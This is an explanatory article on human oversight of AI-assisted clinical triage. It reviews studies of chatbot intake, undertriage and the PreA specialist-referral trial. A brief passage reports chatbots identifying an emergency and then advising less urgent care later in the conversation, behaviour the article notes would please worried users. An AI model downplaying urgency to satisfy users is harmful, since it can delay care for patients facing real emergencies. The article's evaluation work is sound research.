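# Human override in AI-assisted clinical triage: designing and evaluating intake, risk scoring and routing

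## What clinical triage decides and where AI enters it

Clinical triage is the process of deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where, before anyone has made a full diagnosis. Emergency departments, telephone lines and general practices rely on it because at busy times more people ask for help than staff can see. Triage ends in a disposition, a recommended course of action such as self-care, a routine appointment or an ambulance. Nurses, doctors and trained telephone assistants have traditionally made this decision, but in some clinics and hospitals software now makes part of it. This raises the questions of how staff can overrule the software in time and how to tell whether staff and software together are safe.

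Triage nurses can judge urgency without making a diagnosis. For example, a nurse can decide that a patient with chest pain should see a doctor within the hour without knowing whether the pain comes from the heart or a pulled muscle. Medical knowledge also does not guarantee good triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three AI models on patients' questions about respiratory disease. Some answers contained relevant information about the disease but failed the study's main test because they omitted an essential warning sign.

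### One patient, three stages

An invented patient, a woman of 58, goes to her general practice's website on a Monday morning and types that she has had "pressure" in her chest since yesterday. It comes on when she climbs stairs. She has no known heart disease and thinks it is indigestion. *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage* (Manten, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2020) reports that about one primary care consultation in 50 concerns chest pain, and that between 1.5% and 10% of those patients have an underlying heart condition. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that monthly online requests to general practices in England rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million two years later.

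Intake collects her symptoms and relevant history at first contact, including when the pressure began, what brings it on, whether it spreads to the arm, and which medicines she takes. Errors at this stage are mostly gaps in this information. She may leave something out, the form may omit a relevant question, or software may fail to connect her word "pressure" with angina, which is chest discomfort caused by reduced blood flow to the heart. Alamoudi and colleagues give this connection as an example of how language processing can help patients who don't use medical terms.

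Triage records often have gaps even when a trained person takes the call. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,254 adults who contacted an out-of-hours primary care service in Alkmaar, the Netherlands, about chest pain. The records lacked the type of pain for 34.8% of them and accompanying symptoms, such as sweating or nausea, for 40.7%. The researchers counted unrecorded symptoms as absent, so they could not distinguish patients who didn't have a symptom from those who were never asked about it.

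Risk scoring turns the answers into a number or category that estimates how likely she is to have, or soon suffer, a serious outcome. The Marburg Heart Score, a checklist that researchers developed to help general practitioners rule out coronary artery disease, is simple enough to work by hand. It has five items, worth one point each:

- age (55 or over for men, 65 or over for women)
- known vascular disease
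- pain that gets worse with exercise
- pain that pressing on the chest does not reproduce
- the patient's own belief that the heart is the cause

The woman scores 2, one point for her pain on the stairs and one because pressing on her chest doesn't change the pain. In *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*, Manten, De Clercq and colleagues (2022) tested the checklist on earlier records from the same Dutch service and found that a threshold of 2 points for high urgency worked best. If the form had left out the question about exertion, her points would still be added correctly, but she would score 1 and wrongly fall below that threshold.

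Routing sends her to a place, person or appointment based on that urgency. It also depends on the service itself, such as who is on duty and whether the practice can record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. A high score does little good if her message goes to an inbox that nobody opens until Wednesday. But routing can also make up for an earlier mistake. If a nurse calls every patient who reports chest pressure within minutes of receiving the message, she is safer even if her score was wrong.

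### The Emergency Severity Index

She might skip the website and walk into an emergency department. In the United States a nurse there would most likely sort her with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its use at 94% of US emergency departments. The nurse works through up to four questions, in order:

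- A. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
- B. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is usually 2.
- C. How many types of resource, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? Several make level 3, one makes level 4 and none makes level 5.
- D. Are the vital signs dangerous, for instance a heart rate above 100 in an adult? If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

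Active chest pain that suggests a heart attack is level 2 if the patient is stable, but level 1 if the patient has a systolic blood pressure of 80 and signs of poor circulation. The handbook recommends an ECG within ten minutes for chest pain, and an abnormal tracing puts the patient in level 2.

Two of the handbook's instructions apply directly to override. A nurse who changes a patient's level before a doctor has seen the patient must document the change in condition, the reason for the new level and the action that followed. The level should also reflect only the patient's risk. The Emergency Nurses Association describes colleagues who press triage nurses to downgrade patients because the department is full, and calls the practice dangerous. Such a downgrade in effect alters the risk score to solve a routing problem, and staff who see the patient later cannot tell how ill the patient was.

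### Two errors and their costs

Undertriage means assigning a patient a lower urgency than the reference standard, and overtriage means assigning a higher one. The reference standard may be an expert's judgement or, as in the 2022 Dutch study, the patient's later outcome. Manten and colleagues studied 1,433 people with chest pain whom assistants had triaged with the Netherlands Triage Standard, a fixed set of questions that leads to an urgency code. They checked who had a "major event" within six weeks, meaning death or an urgent condition that needed hospital treatment.

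| Urgency under the protocol | Major event | No major event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (care within an hour) | 195 | 691 | 886 |
| Low | 40 | 507 | 547 |
| Total | 235 | 1,198 | 1,433 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients whom the system rates urgent, which here is 195 / (195 + 40), or 83.0%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it rates non-urgent, which is 507 / (507 + 691), or 42.3%. The 40 patients were undertriaged, and the 691 were overtriaged.

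Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. If well-calibrated software gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk, about ten of them should have the event. Good calibration alone does not make a triage tool useful. A program that gave all 1,433 callers the group's average risk of 16.4% would match the overall rate exactly but would not distinguish higher-risk callers from lower-risk ones.

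A missed heart attack can kill, while a false alarm usually means a journey, some tests and a fright. Manten and colleagues therefore argue in the 2026 study that missing urgent cases matters more in telephone triage than raising false alarms. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* (2026), which tested a language model on written cases, makes a similar comparison for conditions such as an infected joint, where delay can do irreversible damage. It adds that overtriage has drawbacks too. Needless emergency visits use up staff and beds that other patients are waiting for.

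Somebody has to judge how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because the choice of threshold depends on it. At a threshold of two points, the Marburg Heart Score would have missed 42 of the 235 major events in the 2022 study and raised 494 false alarms. At one point, it would have missed only 5 but raised 1,026 false alarms. The lower threshold therefore adds about 14 false alarms for each extra event it catches. A service that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should use the lower threshold, if it has the staff to see all those people.

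The consequences of undertriage also depend on what happens next. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, examined records from 21 Californian emergency departments. Among patients with aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, those who were undertriaged waited longer for doctors to order a scan (46.1 minutes against 37.2) and the drug that protects the artery (48.3 against 30.7). Among patients with a major type of heart attack, the time to an ECG order differed by less than a minute, although 16.1% of them had been assigned only triage level 3. The difference was probably small because all 21 departments let triage nurses start an ECG under a standing protocol.

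Nurses make both errors without AI. In an earlier study of 5.3 million visits to the same departments, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared the levels nurses assigned with the treatment patients went on to need. They estimated undertriage at 3.3% of visits and overtriage at 28.9%. Only 65.9% of the patients who needed critical treatment had received level 1 or 2. The overall undertriage rate can stay low even when nurses miss a third of these patients, because most visitors to an emergency department do not need critical treatment. The study covers an older version of the ESI, and nurses' accuracy was assessed using information that emerged only later, but it is still the sort of baseline to measure software against.

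### Kinds of software

Alamoudi and colleagues separate three types of system by who uses them and for what. Symptom checkers advise patients directly, often with no clinician involved. Clinical decision support works inside the clinician's records and offers alerts, risk scores or guideline advice. AI triage collects information from the patient and recommends an urgency level or route, with or without a clinician's oversight. The types overlap, since AI triage can be part of a symptom checker or feed a decision support tool. Many online consultation forms contain no AI.

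Who can override the AI's output depends on where that output goes. If the woman with chest pressure consults a standalone chatbot, no clinician receives the conversation and only she can reject the advice. In an integrated deployment, the output enters a clinic's records, queues or appointments, where staff can act on it.

These systems also use different techniques, which fail in different ways. A fixed rule always gives the same output for the same answers, and anyone can trace how it got there, but it is only as good as the judgement behind it. A panel produced the original Dutch chest pain protocol by consensus, and nobody validated it before services began to use it. Its publishers revised it in October 2024. When Manten and colleagues tested the revision on 280 of their patients, it missed 22 of 36 major events, while the older version missed one. Some of those misses may be due to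 gaps in the intake data, because the original triage had not included several of the new questions and the researchers again had to treat unrecorded symptoms as absent.

A statistical risk model takes its weights from the outcomes of past patients. It can find patterns that no panel would have written down, but it may perform worse in populations other than the one it was built on. The Marburg Heart Score, whose points come from such an analysis, separated patients with and without coronary disease well in repeated validations (0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly in Southeast Asia (0.66). In the 2022 Dutch records, it produced far fewer false alarms than the protocol, with almost the same number of misses. The 2026 study, which followed patients forward in time, did not confirm this result. The score's sensitivity was 88.9%, against 97.2% for the protocol,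 though with only 36 major events, that difference was three patients.

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text and generates text in reply, so it can take the woman's message as she wrote it, but it does not apply a rule the way a calculator does. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to weight the items of a standard score for blood clots in the lung, without naming the score. It returned the published points in all 20 runs. They then had it rate all 384 possible patient profiles as low, intermediate or high risk. Its ratings matched the score for 62.6% of profiles when the prompt listed only the findings present, and for 41.7% when the prompt also listed the absent ones. Running the same prompt again changed the category for about a quarter of profiles. The patients were synthetic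 and the model was never told to use the score, so the study measured disagreement with the score rather than harm to patients, but it does suggest that ordinary code should add up the points.

Mixed designs, which combine statistical methods with rules, are not new. In *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems*, Siira, Johansson and Nygren (2025) found them in 68 of 86 studies of automated history-taking and triage published by September 2022.

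### Four arrangements of human oversight

In an override, a person replaces the system's urgency or routing decision for one patient. A stop interrupts a conversation or suspends the whole system. Both also exist without AI. For example, the Dutch telephone assistants can already depart from the protocol's urgency code after consulting the doctor on duty. What either can achieve depends on when the person intervenes.

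Under prior approval, the software drafts a disposition and nothing happens until a staff member accepts or changes it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) calls this "human-in-the-loop". The review catches a wrong "routine appointment" before it reaches the woman with chest pressure, provided that someone opens her file soon; a four-hour wait for approval would itself delay her care. The reviewer may also approve the draft without scrutiny. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. High agreement between staff and software may be a sign of this bias or of good software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) treats a human check as nominal where clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack the time to question outputs or have too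 many outputs to review.

With reversal, the software acts first and staff can undo its decision. It books the woman for Thursday and tells her so, and a nurse reads the file later. Poursoltan and colleagues test whether staff detect errors while they can still be corrected. A Thursday booking leaves time for a phone call, though three days may be too long for her heart. Advice to stay at home and take an antacid takes effect as soon as she reads it, before the nurse has read the file.

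In live monitoring, a clinician follows the conversation as it happens and can interrupt. The clinician can correct the intake while the patient is still answering, for example by asking about the stairs. This requires the clinician's attention for the whole conversation, though that attention is divided if they monitor several at once.

In sampled review, staff read a share of cases afterwards. If they read 5%, a given patient's case has a one in 20 chance of being read, and by then the advice has probably already had its effect. Sampled review is useful for finding patterns, such as a form that repeatedly omits questions about exertion. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* accepts later audit for administrative tasks but calls for stronger controls beforehand when the output concerns diagnosis or treatment.

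The usual labels blur these differences. Poursoltan and colleagues use "human-on-the-loop" for software that acts first and staff who review later, which covers both reversal and sampled review. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, uses the same phrase for a person who monitors in real time. A hospital that buys a system with a "human on the loop" therefore can't tell from the label whether staff will monitor it in real time or review its actions later. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) recommends that institutions specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information, with what authority to override or reverse it, and how they document the review. For the woman with chest pressure, that could mean a named nurse who must review her case within minutes, sees the patient's own words next to the score, and can call an ambulance without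 approval.

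## Patients asking a chatbot on their own

The woman with chest pressure may describe her symptoms to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT instead of opening her practice's website. About 16% of US adults ask an AI chatbot for health advice at least once a month, according to *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a 2026 commentary by a patient safety specialist in San Francisco.

A patient's conversation with a chatbot can go wrong because the chatbot lacks a fact it needs, because it misjudges the facts it has, or because the patient doesn't act on good advice. A clinician who later saw the conversation could correct some of these failures much more easily than others.

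### A randomised trial with the public

The most direct evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The trial recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each participant one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a disposition on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right disposition for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

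The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without a participant in between.

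| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to participants | Right disposition, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right disposition in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right disposition about as often as participants using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

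The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% is steep, but the disposition matters more for triage, and the models' own errors were the larger problem there. Even when given every fact, the models chose the wrong disposition in about 44% of cases. Putting a person between the scenario and the model lowered accuracy by at least another 12 percentage points. The scoring was strict, and recommending the emergency department when the doctors wanted an ambulance counted as wrong.

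The trial showed that these three models gave people no measurable help in choosing a disposition. It doesn't quite support Ranji's conclusion that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage, because participants without a chatbot chose no more accurately.

The participants were also acting out a script, without the fear or pain of a real emergency. They took part between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. No later trial appears to have repeated the experiment with people using models from late 2026.

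A model that scores higher on medical exams may not help its users more. In several cases a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about a scenario's topic while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, which chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario only weakly predicted those of real people. The newer studies below all use written cases or simulated patients, so their results call for caution.

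### Poor information

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a typical sign of bleeding around the brain. A triage nurse would have asked how the headache began. The missing detail probably explains part of the difference in advice, but a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis and deserves urgent attention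 however it starts.

Newer models also tend to give advice before they have asked enough. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases in which the patient's first message is vague and the danger becomes clear only later. In July 2026 they tested the cases on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one case, the patient first writes that they are throwing up and it may be food poisoning. The patient later mentions diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and strange breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

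In nine of the 12 runs, the model offered self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models' first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about long-term illness or medicines. The models did better when the opening message was "chest hurt", and all three replied with emergency warnings and questions. The woman with chest pressure, who believes she has indigestion, might therefore get a safer response by typing "chest" than by typing "indigestion".

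Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice, and to finish with a summary the patient could read to a clinician. With the instruction, the models no longer gave early self-care advice in any of the 12 runs, and they provided summaries in ten, up from none. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start. The study used four cases, each run once per model and condition, so it shows that the problem occurs but does not measure how common it is.

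A clinician can fill in missing information by asking the patient, but first has to notice that it is missing. A neat summary can make the gap harder to notice. If the chatbot never asked about diabetes, the summary will probably not mention it, and a nurse who reads only the summary could assume the patient does not have it. The blank fields in the Dutch telephone records posed the same problem.

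### Poor judgement in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature, on 7 January 2026. Over the next few days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, submitted 960 prompts to it. They had written two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the prompt included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying the symptoms were nothing serious. Each prompt contained the whole case, so a user could not leave information out.

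ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. Among the cases with a single correct answer, it undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), choosing C each time. It also overtriaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses, but never chose D for them.

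The 64 emergency responses covered only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health undertriaged the patient in 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack and five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis. In an additional test with stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection, it undertriaged the patient in none of 128 responses. The headline figure of about half therefore comes mostly from 32 versions of one asthma case and cannot be used as a rate for emergencies in general.

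The asthma failures still look like poor judgement. The patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without full relief, and in the version with measurements, his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health described this as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, then cited his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Adding measurements raised its accuracy across all urgency levels from 54.6% to 77.9% but did not help in the emergencies.

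In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable, 13.3% of recommendations shifted when the prompt included a misleading remark from a friend or family member, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. Nearly all of the shifted recommendations stayed within the acceptable range. The results for the banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line were more troubling. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the prompt added normal test results.

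OpenAI told Pulse, a news site for health professionals, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model.

### The dispute over the test format

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) developed the first of those objections. Unlike most patients' messages to chatbots, the original prompt told the model to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question.

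The first experiment used 17 new scenarios and five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Accuracy was 63.6% under the exam-style rules and 70.1% when the models answered patient-style messages freely. The difference was much larger in the asthma case. When asked for a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in four of 25 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Both recommended it in all 25 runs when asked the same thing in free text. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

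An earlier version of the paper reported only this experiment and concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since narrowed that claim because a second experiment produced evidence against it. They ran the 60 original cases, without the variations in race, sex and circumstances, on six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

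| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Undertriage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text made the models look worse. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges and converted each free-text answer into a letter. Much of the apparent undertriage arose in that conversion. Answers to the asthma patient without measurements typically told him to be seen today, within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department, but the scale has no letter for same-day care, so the judges converted this advice to a C. Also, 60% of all free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report,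 such as a glucose reading, and the single-message test gave the patient no chance to reply.

The reply makes it hard to treat 51.6% as a measure of how dangerous consumer chatbots are. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. Under the original rules, the six other models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in 12 of 12 runs. ChatGPT Health, which ran on a version of the smaller GPT-5-mini, did so in only three of 16. Both tests used the same format, so the format alone cannot explain the gap.

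The right answer for the asthma patient without measurements is less clear. In every format, the six models sent him to the emergency department in a third of runs or fewer. The three physicians behind the original test called his case an emergency, but a physician who checked answers for the reply thought seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was also defensible. Some of the answers scored as model errors may therefore reflect disagreement among doctors.

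### Other tests of the models' judgement

Whether chatbots appear prone to undertriage or overtriage depends heavily on the test cases. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2, on 45 real cases that people had described online. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. Of the 217 errors made by GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 216 were overtriage. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, which is realistic for people seeking advice online, but the study therefore provides little evidence about missed emergencies.

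Tests with more emergencies give mixed results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports undertriage in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital, while the rule-based NHS 111 online checker referred one, a patient with a sudden form of glaucoma, to a nurse by phone.

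*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) reports the worst figures, with GPT-4o-mini undertriaging almost every urgent case in Japanese. The model's most common advice for a sudden severe headache was self-care. But the prompts told it to behave as a layperson and avoid diagnosis, which may partly explain the result. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, older model.

More information does not help much if a model doesn't revise its first assessment, and tests that use a single message cannot expose this problem. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models nurse–patient conversations in growing portions and asked for an Emergency Severity Index level at five points. The models picked up relevant facts from later turns, but they gave the correct level a lower probability as the conversation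 went on.

A chatbot can also identify an emergency correctly and then advise less urgent care later in the conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026) found this when it used simulated users to test chatbots for hearing problems in South Africa, diabetes coaching in Kenya and a respiratory programme in India. This behaviour would have scored well on ordinary measures of user satisfaction, since a worried person may be glad to hear that the hospital can wait.

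Few of these tests include the models available in late 2026. Among those that name their models, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (August 2026) includes one of the newest, Claude Fable 5, alongside GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It uses each model's estimate of the probability that a patient needs emergency care to show how many unnecessary referrals a service would have to accept to miss fewer emergencies. This separates errors in estimating risk from disagreements about the threshold for referral, which a single-letter answer cannot do. A remote clinic and a crowded city hospital could use the same estimate and reasonably set different thresholds.

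Poor judgement is the failure a downstream clinician can correct most directly, because the relevant facts are already in the conversation. A nurse who reads that a man has used his inhaler four times and is still wheezing can change "within 24 to 48 hours" to "now" without asking him anything. But the nurse has to read it within minutes, and a standalone chatbot has no nurse reviewing its conversations.

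### Advice not followed

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the largest loss of correct conditions came at the end of the conversation, when some participants didn't use a correct answer the model had given them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants named one in barely a third of their final answers.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct, so participants who disregarded suggestions were not simply being stubborn. Of the conditions participants then named, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than in the models' own lists. People without medical training had little basis for choosing among the suggestions. Two participants appeared to treat the chatbot like a person when they explained their choices, and one said it "seemed pretty confident".

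Advice about what to do can be just as hard to make sense of. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), the reply to a vague question about dizziness combined self-care advice, a conditional warning to seek urgent care and a request for more information. Hua and colleagues show a ChatGPT reply to the vomiting patient that began with sips of water and bland food, and asked about major medical conditions only near the end. A patient who read only the first few paragraphs might have believed it was food poisoning.

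The trial measured which conditions and dispositions people chose on a screen. It could not measure whether they would have gone to hospital, because nobody had to find transport, miss work or pay a bill. Real patients might follow urgent advice more often because they are frightened, or less often because care is expensive.

Overriding the urgency level doesn't help a patient who ignores correct advice, because the level is already right. Staff would need to know that the chatbot told her to come in, notice that she hasn't, and call her. A chatbot linked to a clinic, such as the one in the PreA trial, can at least add her to a list of expected patients.

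## A chatbot linked to the specialist's clinic: the PreA trial

PreA, short for "pre-assessment", is a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist and writes a referral report for the specialist. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it between February and April 2025 at two teaching hospitals in western China. Many patients in China go to a hospital without seeing a general practitioner first, so the specialist has no referral letter.

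The patients in the trial were already in the waiting room and due to see a specialist. PreA did not decide how urgently they needed care or where they should go, and nobody had to follow its advice to reach a doctor. The trial therefore tested intake, with some diagnosis, and provides little evidence about risk scoring or routing.

### How PreA takes a history

PreA runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The patient or an accompanying relative speaks or types to it on a phone. In the first stage, PreA asks about the patient's symptoms and history, with a target of eight to ten turns. In the second stage, it names one to three possible diagnoses and gives the evidence for and against each. The evidence against is meant to make readers less likely to fix on the first suggestion.

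PreA then writes the referral report, which contains:

- the patient's details, main complaint and symptoms
- medical and family history
- possible diagnoses
- suggested tests and treatment
- a short summary

For the woman with chest pressure, the report might list angina and acid reflux, with her pain on the stairs as evidence for angina. The specialist reads the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation. Tao and colleagues chose the phone so that doctors could not paste the text into their notes. As a result, someone who later reviewed the hospital's notes might not be able to tell what the specialist had read.

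The team developed PreA with patients, carers, community health workers, nurses and doctors from 11 provinces, who tried to provoke harmful or biased answers. It also made a second version by training the model further on recordings of 515 primary care consultations, and compared the two on 300 simulated patients. The second version performed worse. It gave no diagnosis in 30.0% of cases and suggested no tests in 39.3% when it should have. It also skipped questions that guidelines recommend, as the doctors in the recordings had. A clinic that trains intake software on its own past consultations could reproduce the gaps in them.

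### Shorter consultations and higher ratings

The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people to three groups and analysed results for 2,069 of them. Of those analysed, 691 used PreA alone, 689 used it with help from a medical assistant, and 689 had usual care. The 111 specialists came from 24 disciplines. For patients in usual care, the specialists received a report that gave only age and sex.

| Primary outcome | PreA alone | Usual care |
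|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialist's rating of how far the report helped care (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of how easy communication was (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Consultations were 1.27 minutes (28.7%) shorter with PreA alone than with usual care. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report and four seconds reading the age and sex of a usual-care patient, so their net saving was a little over a minute per patient. Patients averaged 3.51 minutes with the chatbot. With that time included, the whole process took about 6.9 minutes with PreA and 4.5 without it. PreA therefore moved work from doctors to patients without reducing the total, though patients may not mind, since they would otherwise have spent those minutes waiting.

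Specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. The researchers matched the two groups afterwards rather than randomising them, so the difference may partly reflect which doctors joined the trial. Waiting times were about the same, at 34 and 35 minutes.

### What the three groups compare

Patients who used PreA alone had no staff help with the chatbot, but a specialist still read the report and then saw them, just as in the group with staff help.

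| | PreA alone | PreA with staff help | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient uses the chatbot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assistant helps the patient use it | No | Yes | No |
| Specialist reads the chatbot's report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist sees the patient and decides on care | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing PreA alone with usual care shows the effect of the whole package, including the interview, the suggested diagnoses and the report. As *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (2026) points out, this package does more than take a history, so the trial cannot show which part saved the time. Of the 72 doctors who found PreA useful, 63 valued the suggested diagnoses and 56 valued the history.

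Comparing the two PreA groups shows only the effect of the assistant, who explained that the app worked like the messaging service WeChat and offered technical support. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes without this help and 3.17 minutes with it, and the ratings did not differ significantly either. This suggests that a hospital short of staff could use PreA without an assistant. About 15% of participants had no more than a primary school education, and the time savings were similar at every level of education. But participants had to be able to communicate by phone or have a carer who could, so the trial left out some of the patients most likely to need help.

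Tao and colleagues call the two groups' results equivalent and conclude that PreA can operate autonomously. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, object that a statistically non-significant difference does not show that the groups are equivalent. To show equivalence, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. The objection is correct but matters little for consultation length, because a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the true difference was under 20 seconds.

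The larger problem is that the trial never varied clinical oversight. The assistants were there to help patients use the app, not to check its medical content. The specialists could check it, and they saw patients in both groups. If PreA had left out the woman's pain on the stairs, a cardiologist could have asked her about it a few minutes later, whether or not an assistant had helped her with the app. So the similar results provide no evidence about what would happen if nobody read the report or saw the patient.

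Many dangerous errors would not have shown up in the trial's outcomes. If PreA omitted a vital symptom for one patient in 200, that would affect three or four people in a group of 691, too few to noticeably change the average consultation length or satisfaction score.

### Basu's criticisms

Sanjay Basu, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed the trial in August 2026 in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*. He considers it one of the more rigorous trials of a medical chatbot in real care, but argues that its results support only narrow conclusions.

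Two of the three primary outcomes are ratings that were not fully blinded. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and may have given higher scores because the chatbot was new or because they had received extra attention. Specialists did not know which patients staff had helped, but they could easily tell a full report from a line with age and sex.

Some evidence also suggests that patients' ratings are a poor guide to clinical quality. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for an appointment. Patients preferred it to a basic chatbot, as did clinicians who reviewed the conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. But the clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' own.

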